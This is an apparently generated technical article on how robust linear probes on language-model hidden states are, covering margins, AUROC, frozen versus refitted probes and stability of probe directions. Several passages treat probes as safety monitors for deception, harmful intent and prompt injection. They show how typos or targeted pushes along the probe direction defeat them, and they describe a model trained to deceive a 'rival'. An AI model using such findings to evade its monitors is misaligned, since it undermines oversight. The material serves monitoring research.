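# Robustness of Linear Probes in Large Language Models

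## What a linear probe reads, and the three places where it can fail

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text and scores some property of that text, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. Training the probe does not change the language model. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described such probes in 2016, and early work on language models mostly used them to look for grammatical properties such as parts of speech and verb tense. Newer probes target truthfulness, deception and harmful intent, and researchers propose them as monitors because they take little extra compute to run alongside a model that already produces the numbers they need. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) classifies probing as a "concept-based" method, in which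 the researcher first picks a concept and then looks for what corresponds to it inside the network.

A probe that separates true from false statements in its training data can still fail on a misspelt sentence, or after a developer retrains the model. Its robustness is how reliably its readings stay correct under such changes. When a reading is wrong, the problem may be in the model's internal numbers or only in the classifier, and each needs a different fix.

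### From text to hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. This vector is a long list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then updates each vector by adding another vector to it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, and the space containing a layer's hidden states is called that layer's latent space. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states.

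Attention in each layer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. Probes are often trained on it for this reason. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained last-token probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. In Llama-3-8B, the probes did little better than chance on the token's starting vector, which contains no context, but did well at every later layer.

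Why should something like ambition lie along a direction in this space? Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give an argument from the architecture. Layers add to the running vector instead of replacing it, and some of the main parts that pass information on are plain matrix multiplications, including the last step, which turns a hidden state into scores for the next token. A component that reads by weighted sum picks up only what varies along its weights. If a feature is to reach such a reader from many different contexts, it has to show up along the same weights each time. In the simplest case the hidden state h then splits into two parts:

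h = α·d + η

Here d is the concept's fixed direction, α is how strongly the concept is present in this context, and η is everything else, at right angles to d.

The argument applies only to information that the model itself reads linearly. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a non-linear output stage on a modular arithmetic task. In runs where the network did not learn to arrange the numbers in a circle, the output stage reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. So a network can hold and use information that no linear probe finds. The evidence from large language models is more favorable to linear probes. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, by Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, examined 11 models on six scientific topics and found the topics linearly separable, more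 so in the deeper layers.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network's features are organised around the concept. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a world with two underlying variables and passed them through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. The two networks differed only when they predicted the features from the variables instead. At a width of 1,024, the variables explained 99% of the variance in the features of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but about 20% in the random network. Their tests on real networks used vision models, so the same problem is possible in language models but they did not test for it.

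A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to recover the concept on data like the test data. Success with a more powerful classifier would support an even weaker claim. As *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out, a probe that can approximate any function may succeed through its own power, whatever the representation looks like.

### Fitting a probe, its score and its margin

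For their ambition probe, Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 11,854 short texts in pairs. Both members of a pair copy the same sentence structure, and only one expresses ambition. They ran every text through the model, stored a hidden state for each, used 70% of the examples for training and 10% for validation, and kept 20% back for the test. Training adjusts a weight vector w and a constant b by small steps until examples with the concept score above zero and examples without it score below. The score is

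s = w·h + b

and the vector w is the probe direction, along which the score rises fastest.

Suppose a two-dimensional probe has w = (3, 4) and b = −5. A hidden state h = (3, 1) scores 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8, which is positive, so the probe classifies the concept as present. A logistic function can turn the score into a probability, here about 0.9997. The points with score zero form the decision boundary, in this case the line 3x + 4y = 5.

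The raw score is a poor measure of safety, because multiplying w and b by ten gives a score of 80 and moves the boundary nowhere. The margin removes that freedom:

margin = y(w·h + b)/‖w‖

The label y is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and ‖w‖ is the length of w, here √(9 + 16) = 5. If the concept is present, the margin of (3, 1) is 8/5 = 1.6, so the point lies 1.6 units from the boundary on the correct side. If the concept is absent, the margin is −1.6 and the probe is wrong. The point (−1, 0) scores −8, so if its label is "absent", its margin is also 1.6. A margin of 1.6 is large for hidden states of length 3 but negligible for those of length 300.

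Substituting h = α·d + η into the probe's score gives α(w·d) + w·η + b. The reading can go wrong because the concept weakens, which shrinks α, or because the unrelated part η drifts along w. We cannot tell from the score alone which happened. Training rarely finds a w that lines up exactly with d, so some of η nearly always contributes to the score.

### Accuracy, AUROC and the true-positive rate

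Accuracy is the share of test examples that fall on the correct side of the boundary. It depends on where the boundary is and on how common the concept is. For example, if one request in a thousand is harmful, a probe that never flags a request is 99.9% accurate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the boundary is set. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so the scores still separate the two classes. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model to tell a secret bit truthfully to an "ally" and to give the opposite bit to a "rival". A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Reversing the sign of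 its scores would have raised this to 0.994.

There is usually a limit on how many false alarms a monitor may raise, so people also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless cases trigger an alarm, then measure the share of harmful cases caught.

A probe can look robust by AUROC or accuracy even when its true-positive rate drops sharply. Suppose a probe monitors 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, with its threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless ones. At first it catches 90 of the harmful prompts, each of which scores above 99.5% of the harmless ones. Then a change in wording lowers the scores of 30 of those 90, so that they score above only 97% of the harmless prompts and the probe misses them. The true-positive rate drops from 90% to 60%. AUROC is the average, over the harmful prompts, of the share of harmless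 ones they outscore, so it falls by only 0.30 × 0.025, or 0.0075. Accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

A probe's threshold can also fail while its ranking survives. Adding (−2, −2) to every hidden state of the toy probe lowers every score by 14. The positive point now scores −6, so the probe misses it, but the order of the points and the AUROC are unchanged. Raising b by 14 restores the original scores. Adjusting the threshold in this way is called recalibration, and it helps only if the ranking has survived. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of typing errors, tested a probe that reads a single token position to detect prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. At a 1% false-positive rate, about three ordinary typos close together in a message lowered the probe's true-positive rate by about 12 points, while probes that read the full sequence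 lost at most 0.5 points. The typos had changed the single-position probe's ranking, and *Latent Undertow* reports that recalibration alone could not close the gap.

### The latent space, the probe and the downstream task

It helps to sort tests of robustness by the place where the failure would occur.

To check for failure in the latent space, the tester fits a new linear probe on the changed hidden states and scores it on held-out examples of the same kind. This shows whether any linear probe can still read the concept after the change. To check for failure at the probe, the tester applies the old classifier, with its original w and b, to the changed hidden states. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) use the same two terms in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, which follows a model through its training. A frozen probe keeps its original weights, and a refitted probe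 gets new weights at each saved checkpoint.

The downstream task is whatever depends on the concept. It may be the model's own behaviour, such as refusing a request because it is harmful. A probe alone cannot show whether this behaviour still follows the concept after the change. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) notes that its probe tests whether hidden states separate correct from incorrect answers to medical questions, not whether the model gives correct answers. Comparing the model's behaviour with the probe's output gives some evidence, and intervening by editing the hidden states during the run gives stronger evidence. The task may also belong to an outside system that uses the probe's output, such as a filter that blocks prompts above some score. An error in the probe's output then directly affects the decision,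 even if the model understood the prompt.

This threefold division is a way of putting the tests in order, not an established standard. The nearest published scheme comes from robotics. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and they define three properties of a feature:

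- Weak decodability means that a linear probe has low error on new data from the distribution it was trained on.
- Strong decodability means that the same probe, without retraining, also has low error after a change to the input that alters the feature's correct value.
- Steerability concerns the model's actions. The experimenter adds (Δ/‖w‖²)·w to the hidden state, where Δ is the desired change in the probe's score, and compares the resulting actions with those the model takes when its input really has changed in that way.

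Strong decodability tests a frozen probe, and steerability is a downstream test. The scheme has no test that refits the probe on the changed inputs, so by its definitions alone, a failure of strong decodability could mean either that the classifier is outdated or that the concept has been lost.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment also shows that a probe's output can stay stable when it should change, so a test that rewards unchanged output can give a failing probe a high score. Their probe estimated how much of a task remained, and on ordinary data it explained 95% of the variance. They then changed the object named in the instruction from a pear to an apple, while the robot in the images went on handling the pear and so made no progress on the instructed task. The probe's output hardly changed, probably because the probe relied on the images alone.

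In the extreme case, a probe with w = (0, 0) and b = −5 is useless because it scores −5 on every input, even though no disturbance can change its score. A good probe's answer changes when, and only when, the concept changes, so a test needs some examples where the concept changes and others where it stays the same. Negation is useful for the first kind because adding "not" turns a true statement into a false one while leaving almost all the wording the same.

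### Reading frozen and refitted results together

Suppose a change flips the sign of every hidden state in the toy latent space. The positive point moves to (−3, −1) and scores −18, and the negative point moves to (1, 0) and scores −2. The frozen probe now ranks them in the wrong order, but a refitted probe with w = (−3, −4) and b = −5 restores the original scores of 8 and −8, so the hidden states still contain the information needed to separate the points. Now suppose instead that the change sends both points to (1, 0.5). The frozen probe scores both zero, and no choice of weights can separate them.

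The sign flip is one example of a general rule. If a change turns h into Ah + c, where A is any invertible matrix and c any constant vector, then the weights w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w with the constant b′ = b − w′·c reproduce every old score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* requires probes to have this kind of invariance because two networks can carry out the same computation in different coordinates. After any rotation, stretch or shift of the latent space, some linear probe can therefore still give the old scores, but a probe with frozen weights may not. Refitting may miss the ideal weights if there are few examples or if training penalises large weights. A frozen probe can still work after a large change if the representation moves at right angles to w. A measured change in the representation therefore does not by itself mean that a probe has stopped working, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to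 Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes.

Adding the downstream test gives eight combinations. In the table, "editing" means shifting hidden states along the direction of whichever probe works, or along the original direction if neither does.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Editing changes the behaviour as expected | Editing has no such effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old reading holds, and its direction can influence the task. | The probe can serve as a monitor, but there is no evidence that its direction drives the behaviour. |
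| Fails | Works | The concept is still readable and its new direction can influence the task; the old weights are out of date. | The information remains, perhaps as a by-product; a new probe may detect it without offering any control. |
| Works | Fails | The refit is at fault: too few examples, or labels that fit two concepts at once. | The refit is at fault, and the question of use stays open. |
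| Fails | Fails | No linear reading was found, yet the old direction still moves the output, possibly through something other than the concept. | Linear access is probably lost at this layer; the information may survive elsewhere or in non-linear form. |

The case in the second row is common when a probe is applied to new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. When the training data came from a different task, the separation between correct and incorrect answers largely collapsed. Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still did well, so the information was present but the weights learned from the other task did not capture it.

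Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote true and false statements with typos, in odd word order, or in French and Spanish, then trained and tested probes on the rewritten text. On the original statements of one dataset, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The refitted probes scored lower as the rewritten text became less similar to what the model had seen in training. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth is itself brittle, and they argue that tests of a frozen probe, which is not retrained on the rewritten text, cannot show this. They are right about frozen probes, but the frozen result is the one that matters to someone who already runs a monitor. Their conclusion is also limited because a typo in a crucial name may remove the fact that made a statement true, and no representation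 could then preserve it.

The pattern in the third row also occurs. In another part of his study, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that told it to deceive the rival. Truth probes refitted for each of 14 prompts had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival trials. One frozen probe, fitted under a reference prompt, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, so the low scores are not good evidence that some prompts inverted the model's representation of truth. Under one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both had been perfect on held-out ally trials. The refits used only ally trials, where the truth and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the labels cannot determine which of the two a probe will follow elsewhere. A refitted probe is evidence about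 the latent space only if its training data separate the concept from others that usually occur with it, which is also the purpose of control tasks.

Because accuracy has a ceiling, two refitted probes may both score well even when the classes are less separable in one set of activations than in the other. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed a model as it worked through nested true-or-false expressions step by step. Besides training probes, they computed the smallest number of random dimensions needed to keep the two classes linearly separable, a measure that requires no training. By this measure, separability peaked just before the model wrote down an intermediate result and then fell, while probe accuracy stayed high long afterwards.

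Both outcomes in the right-hand columns of the table occur. Ravulapalli and Chadha took one small model at the end of its training and edited its hidden states towards the answer their probe had decoded. This corrected 174 of 271 wrong outputs, while edits of equal size in a random direction corrected 21. They caution that this does not show that the unedited model uses the same direction. Bhardwaj and colleagues' edits to the robot model failed to steer it at all. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, report that linear probes often pick out directions with little causal effect, and that the effect of one direction varies with the context, so a single failed edit is weak evidence that a direction has no effect.

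### Average case and worst case

A probe can be robust to typical changes but fail on changes chosen to cause errors. Average-case robustness is the probe's average performance over a stated distribution of changes, such as random typos or random noise. One measure of it is critical noise, the noise level at which accuracy falls below a set threshold. Worst-case robustness requires the probe's reading to hold for every change up to a given size.

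For a frozen linear probe and a direct push on the hidden state, the margin is the length of the shortest push that reaches the decision boundary. A push δ changes the score by w·δ, whose size is at most ‖w‖·‖δ‖. No push shorter than 1.6 can therefore flip the toy probe's answer at (3, 1). The push (−0.96, −1.28), which has length 1.6 and points directly at the boundary, brings the score to zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues' steering formula gives the same vector for a score change of −8, so the most efficient attack on a linear probe is the same as the standard edit along its direction.

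Random pushes are far weaker than targeted ones, and the gap grows with the number of dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, a random push typically has only 1/√d of its length along any fixed direction, which is 1/64 for Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions. A targeted push of length 1.6 is enough to erase a margin of 1.6, while a random push would typically need to be about 102 units long. Robustness to a lot of random noise is therefore weak evidence that a probe is safe against an adversary.

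A worst-case definition also has to fix a scale. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) defines a robust representation as one whose output distribution stays within a distance ε of its target for all perturbations of length up to τ. It caps the length of the output weights and sets the length of the representation to one. It notes that the definition would otherwise be empty, since one could enlarge the representation until τ no longer mattered. A noise level or margin is likewise uninformative without the typical length of the hidden states.

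Attackers of a deployed system usually control the text and not the hidden states, and no formula as simple as the margin exists for text. Researchers have to search for damaging inputs, and each search tests only the target it was aimed at. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes attacks on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many separate features. Linear probes on the language model's own hidden states, each run on 600 attacked prompts, missed the concept about as often as before, so the hidden states still held the concept in a form the probes could read. But the attacks were designed to disrupt the autoencoder, and a search aimed at the probes might have found inputs that fooled them.

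## Fitting the probe and checking that its direction is stable

Every test of a frozen probe depends on the weights from a single fit. Two researchers with the same hidden states can fit probes that do equally well on held-out examples but point in quite different directions, so it helps to measure how much each fitting choice changes the direction before perturbing anything else.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

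Most probes come from one of two estimators. Logistic regression chooses the w and b that minimise a loss, which Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, write in this form:

L(w, b) = −mean₊[log σ(w·h + b)] − mean₋[log(1 − σ(w·h + b))]

Here σ is the logistic function, and the two averages run over the hidden states with and without the concept. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets its strength.

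The difference of means, also called a mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are the average hidden states of the two classes. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the two members of a matched pair share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Difference of means and logistic regression can be equally accurate yet find different directions, as a toy case shows. Suppose a true statement has the hidden state (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0), and a second feature, say sentence length, adds f·(1, 1), where f varies between −0.5 and 0.5 regardless of whether the statement is true. The second feature averages out, so the difference of means is (2, 0). The direction found by unpenalised logistic regression approaches that of (1, −1), because the second feature cancels along it and every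 true statement scores exactly 1. Both probes classify every example correctly, but their directions are 45 degrees apart. They disagree on a true statement with f = −1.5, which lies at (−0.5, −1.5). The logistic probe still gives it a score of 1, but the difference of means misclassifies it because its first coordinate is negative.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, treat this tilt as a weakness of logistic regression because they want the direction along which the model represents truth. To classify data like the training data, they multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which in the toy case turns it back towards (1, −1). *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) calls the two vectors the normal n, which is perpendicular to the best boundary, and the translation direction t, along which a hidden state moves when only the concept changes. They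 coincide when the concept is uncorrelated with other features. Interventions are needed to determine which one affects the model's behaviour more.

The logistic direction and the difference of means can differ as much in a real model as in the toy example. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted probes for six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, in the small open model OLMo-2 1B. The cosine between the two directions was 0.67 to 0.72, an angle of about 45 degrees. On narrative dilemmas not used to fit either one, both scored the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs. A third estimator, the main axis of variation among the pairwise differences, classified poorly and had a cosine of at most 0.26 with the logistic direction.

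### Penalty, scaling and the number of examples

With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually separate its training data perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this for all 148 concepts they tested in an image model, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. The unpenalised loss then has no minimum, because scaling up the weights always lowers it, so the probe's direction depends on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, while Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, reaches a noticeably different boundary.

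A penalty gives the loss a single minimum, but it also changes the probe's direction. When λ is very large, the best w is close to zero, where the loss falls fastest along μ₊ − μ₋, so the solution is approximately (μ₊ − μ₋)/(2λ). Heavily penalised logistic regression therefore gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means, and lowering λ moves the direction away from it.

Too little penalty also causes problems. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares concentrate their weight on directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. For uncorrelated coordinates, least squares gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the label divided by its variance. A coordinate with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. A coordinate with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001, which is typical with 100 examples, gets a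 weight of 10. A penalty that adds 0.1 to both denominators changes the weights to about 0.45 and 0.01. The paper concludes that an unpenalised probe shouldn't be expected to find the directions the network uses, though it doesn't guarantee that a penalised one will.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) centres the data by subtracting the training mean, which changes only the constant b if b is not penalised. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation also changes how the penalty acts, because a coordinate that varies little then needs a smaller weight to have the same effect and so is penalised less. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses λ = 10 on coordinates scaled to mean zero and variance one, and applies the same scaling to new samples. A frozen probe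 requires this, because recomputing the mean and standard deviation on new data changes the probe even if its weights stay the same. Since the scaling is part of the probe, two directions are comparable only after conversion back to the original coordinates.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a probe's direction varies when it is refitted with the same concept examples but a new random draw of N comparison examples. They measured variability as the sum of the variances of all the weights across refits, and proved that for penalised logistic regression it shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Using ten times as many comparison examples therefore cuts the variance by a factor of ten and the typical error by a factor of about three. Experiments with N from 10 to 300 showed the same pattern for images, tables and text, including hidden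 states from the language model SmolLM2-1.7B. On tabular data, the difference of means was the steadiest of the estimators compared for a given amount of computing time.

The theorem covers only the randomness from sampling the comparison examples. The concept examples stay fixed, so a different set of them could lead to a different limit. Some decisions can also vary even when the direction is stable. Wenkmann and Garreau measured the share of inputs for which moving along the concept direction raises a given output. In most settings, the variance of this share stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to inputs where the effect is close to zero and its sign keeps changing. Similarly, a probe's classification of examples with a margin near zero can flip between refits.

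### Refitting on seeds, resamples and disjoint halves

The basic stability test is to refit the probe under changes that should not affect the result. The weakest version changes only the random seed. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) used three seeds for each of seven models and reported standard deviations in probe accuracy between 0 and 0.064. For one model, accuracy was 0.625 with all three seeds, but identical accuracies don't show whether the three probe directions agreed.

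Random seeds can still affect directions a great deal. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the average cosine between the six moral directions over 37 checkpoints of the model's training. In an early run without fixed seeds, resumed in batches, the cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at regular intervals. With fixed seeds, the jumps disappeared. The accuracy curve looked the same in both runs.

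Resampling the training data is a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson had 32 training pairs per moral concern, so each probe fitted 2,049 parameters to 64 examples. Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs with replacement, refitted the probe, and repeated this 200 times, counting a direction as stable if the refitted directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the full-data direction. Accuracy was close to perfect at nearly every layer, but in layers 0 to 5 the average cosines were only about 0.74 to 0.80. From layer 6 onwards, all but one were above 0.8, and that one fell just short.

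That threshold is more lenient than it looks, because each resample reuses examples that were also used to compute the full-data direction. For a difference of means in a high-dimensional space containing only noise, the expected cosine between the resampled and full-data directions is still about 0.71. By the same calculation, 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.44 between two independent samples of that size. The high held-out accuracy rules out pure noise here, but the directions may be much less stable than 0.8 suggests. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated directions in a larger model from an independently written set of moral vignettes, their cosines with the original directions were between 0.07 and 0.21, although five vignettes per concern is a very small sample.

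To avoid the overlap, the tester splits the examples into two disjoint halves, keeping matched pairs together, fits one probe on each half, and computes the cosine between the two directions. If the probes fit only noise, the expected cosine is zero. If each half gives the true direction plus independent noise as long as that direction, the cosine is 0.5, and by the 1/N law four times as much data should raise it to 0.8. *Pretty Linear Liars* also treats failure to replicate on a disjoint sample of prompts as one sign of a spurious direction.

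Besides comparing the refitted probes' directions, the tester should use each probe to score the same held-out hidden states, then record how well the scores correlate and how many decisions change.

### Why plain cosine misleads

Two refits can have noticeably different weight directions and still produce almost perfectly correlated scores. For example, the weights w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1) have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71. If the data's coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 0.01, the scores h₁ and h₁ + h₂ have covariance 1 and variances 1 and 1.01, so they correlate at 1/√1.01, or 0.995, and the two probes are practically equivalent. If the second coordinate's variance were 100, the cosine would still be 0.71, but the correlation would be 0.10.

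Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a measure that takes the data into account:

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states on the data of interest. Since uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the measure is the correlation between those scores, which is 0.995 in the example.

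Their main result is that when a probe w is fitted on one dataset and applied to another, its AUROC on the new data is almost a linear function of its Mahalanobis cosine with a reference probe fitted on the new data. The derivation assumes two classes of equal size and normally distributed scores within each class.

1. Let δ be the difference between the class means on the new data and S the average covariance within the classes. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio is s = w·δ/√(wᵀSw).
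2. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀSw. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so it equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. No direction has a higher ratio than S⁻¹δ, known as Fisher's discriminant. It serves as the reference probe, and z denotes its ratio.
4. The total covariance is Σ = S + ¼δδᵀ. Putting this into the definition gives MCS = (s/z)·√((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4)), which approaches s/√(4 + s²) when z is large.

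The Mahalanobis cosine and the AUROC both rise with s and then level off. Their curves bend in similar ways, so plotting the AUROC against the cosine gives a nearly straight line. At s = 1 the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and at s = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. The line has a slope of 1/√π, about 0.56, around the middle for any task, and it flattens near the top.

Ying and colleagues tested this on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, using two Llama models and one Qwen model. They fitted the reference probe and the covariance on half of each target dataset and measured AUROC on the other half. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 93% to 99% of the variance in AUROC. A linear fit on the plain cosine explained 44% for truthfulness in Llama-3.3-70B and 6% for the general language tasks.

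The rule explained less of the variance when the probes were differences of means, 79% rather than 98%. In simulations, it also weakened when the classes were very unequal in size or hard to separate. Ignoring correlations between coordinates reduced the variance explained on the general language tasks from 94% to 0.2%, so dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is not enough. The method also needs labelled examples from the new data, which could be used to measure AUROC directly, so it is more useful for explaining why a probe transfers than for avoiding the test.

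If refits of a probe have a high Mahalanobis cosine on held-out data, they are interchangeable on data of that kind. A low plain cosine is still a warning, because refits that differ along a feature that barely varies in that data will disagree once the feature starts to vary. A similar effect may explain a result in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probed for the correctness of answers. Across three seeds, AUROC on familiar data had a standard deviation below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but for two models the results on other datasets varied by about 0.20.

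### Moving the labels instead of the data

All these tests keep the question fixed. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) instead kept the hidden states fixed and changed which statements counted as true. They call a model's representation of truth stable if the probe's boundary does not move under such changes.

The experiments used sixteen open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and covered three domains: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Each domain included true statements, false statements and two kinds that were neither true nor false. Synthetic statements concern invented things that cannot have appeared in any model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Fictional statements concern invented things that probably appeared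 often in the training data, such as Gotham City. Random vectors with the same mean and variance as real hidden states served as a control.

For each model and domain, they fitted a baseline probe to separate true statements from everything else, using a maximum-margin method that reads all the tokens of a statement. They then moved one of the extra groups into the "true" class and refitted the probe on the same data split. To compare the two boundaries, they measured the cosine between the weight vectors and the change in the bias term, and counted the true test statements that the two probes classified differently. The table gives the share of true test statements classified differently, over all sixteen models.

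| Domain | Synthetic counted as true | Fictional counted as true | Random vectors counted as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medical uses | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Adding synthetic statements to the "true" class changed the probe by far the most. For word definitions, the new boundary was often nearly perpendicular to the old one. Surprisingly, most of the changed classifications there were from true to not true. The probe stopped classifying about a third of the true statements as true, even though the "true" class had grown. Adding only the fictional statements that are correct within their stories changed the probe about as little as adding all the fictional statements.

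The distances between the groups help to explain the difference. Dies and colleagues measured how far apart the groups' hidden states were using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one distribution has to move to become the other. For cities, false statements were 0.40 from true ones, synthetic statements 0.58 and fictional statements 2.28. A boundary that includes the synthetic statements but excludes the false ones must pass through a region where the groups are close together, whereas the fictional statements are far from that region. Spelling doesn't explain how close the groups are across domains, since fictional statements were more like true ones in their letter patterns for cities than for word definitions, but further from them in latent space.

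Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends on how familiar a model is with the content. The data fit that conclusion, but other things varied along with familiarity. Random vectors are entirely unfamiliar, yet they moved the boundary less than synthetic statements did in every domain, and less than fictional ones did for word definitions. The size of the relabelled group also varied. The word data contain 3,500 synthetic statements and only 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling most of the "true" class was synthetic. The baseline probe was also weaker in the less stable domains. It correctly classified about 94% of the true statements about cities but only 70% of the true definitions.

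A probe's boundary can move when its labels change even if the model represents truth well. Dies and colleagues argue that because the hidden states are fixed, the movement reveals real weaknesses in how the model represents truth, but fixed hidden states also mean that the model did nothing differently. Suppose a model keeps true, false and synthetic statements in three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Separating the true cluster from the other two requires one direction, and separating the false cluster from the other two requires another, 60 degrees away. The cosine between these directions is 0.5, although nothing is wrong with the representation and no true or false statement changes sides.

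Statements that change sides are better evidence, but not conclusive. If the three clusters lie on a line with the false one in the middle, no linear boundary can separate it from the other two, so the probe makes mistakes even if the model keeps all three perfectly apart. The test therefore measures whether a new grouping is linearly separable, which is useful to know about a latent space but doesn't establish whether the model represents truth unreliably. For someone building a truth probe, deciding how to classify statements about unknown things is part of defining the concept, and that decision can change the verdict on a large share of ordinary true statements.

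### Graded belief stability

A later measure keeps the meaning of "true" fixed and changes the context of a statement. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from an idea in the philosophy of belief: a stable belief should stay probable when one supposes anything else that one doesn't reject. They use a probe that assigns each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither, and they count a statement as believed if "true" comes out highest. The stability of a believed statement P is then

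γ(P) = the share of other statements x, not classed as false, for which Pr(P | x) > t

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements. Pr(P | x) is estimated by running the sentence "Given x, P" through the model and applying a separate probe trained on such conditionals. A γ of 0.9 means the belief holds under nine out of ten suppositions.

Across twelve instruction-tuned models, typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medical uses and 0.74 for definitions. A statement's own probability predicted less than half of the variation in γ. Part of the remaining variation was shared across models. In 99% of comparisons between two models, the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile in both. This overlap could reflect the models' knowledge, the sentences themselves or the use of the same probing method on every model.

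As a check on behaviour, Dies and colleagues matched statements that had almost the same probability but different stability, then had a simulated user dispute the model's answer three times. The model's confidence moved more for the less stable statements in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. Most of the effects were small, and only 11 of the 36 had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero.

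They also repeated the analysis with a support vector machine, which looks for a wide-margin boundary, and with a difference-of-means probe. The support vector machine broadly reproduced the results. The difference of means did so less well. The domains were harder to tell apart, the probabilities were less consistent with each other, and the link with behaviour weakened. Class averages shift when the mix of "neither" statements changes, and γ depends on exact probabilities across three classes, which a difference of means isn't designed to estimate. A different way of estimating Pr(P | x) pushed most values of γ towards 1 but ranked the statements similarly, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. The ranking of a model's beliefs by stability is therefore more reliable than any particular value of γ.

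## Checking that the probe reads the concept and not something correlated with it

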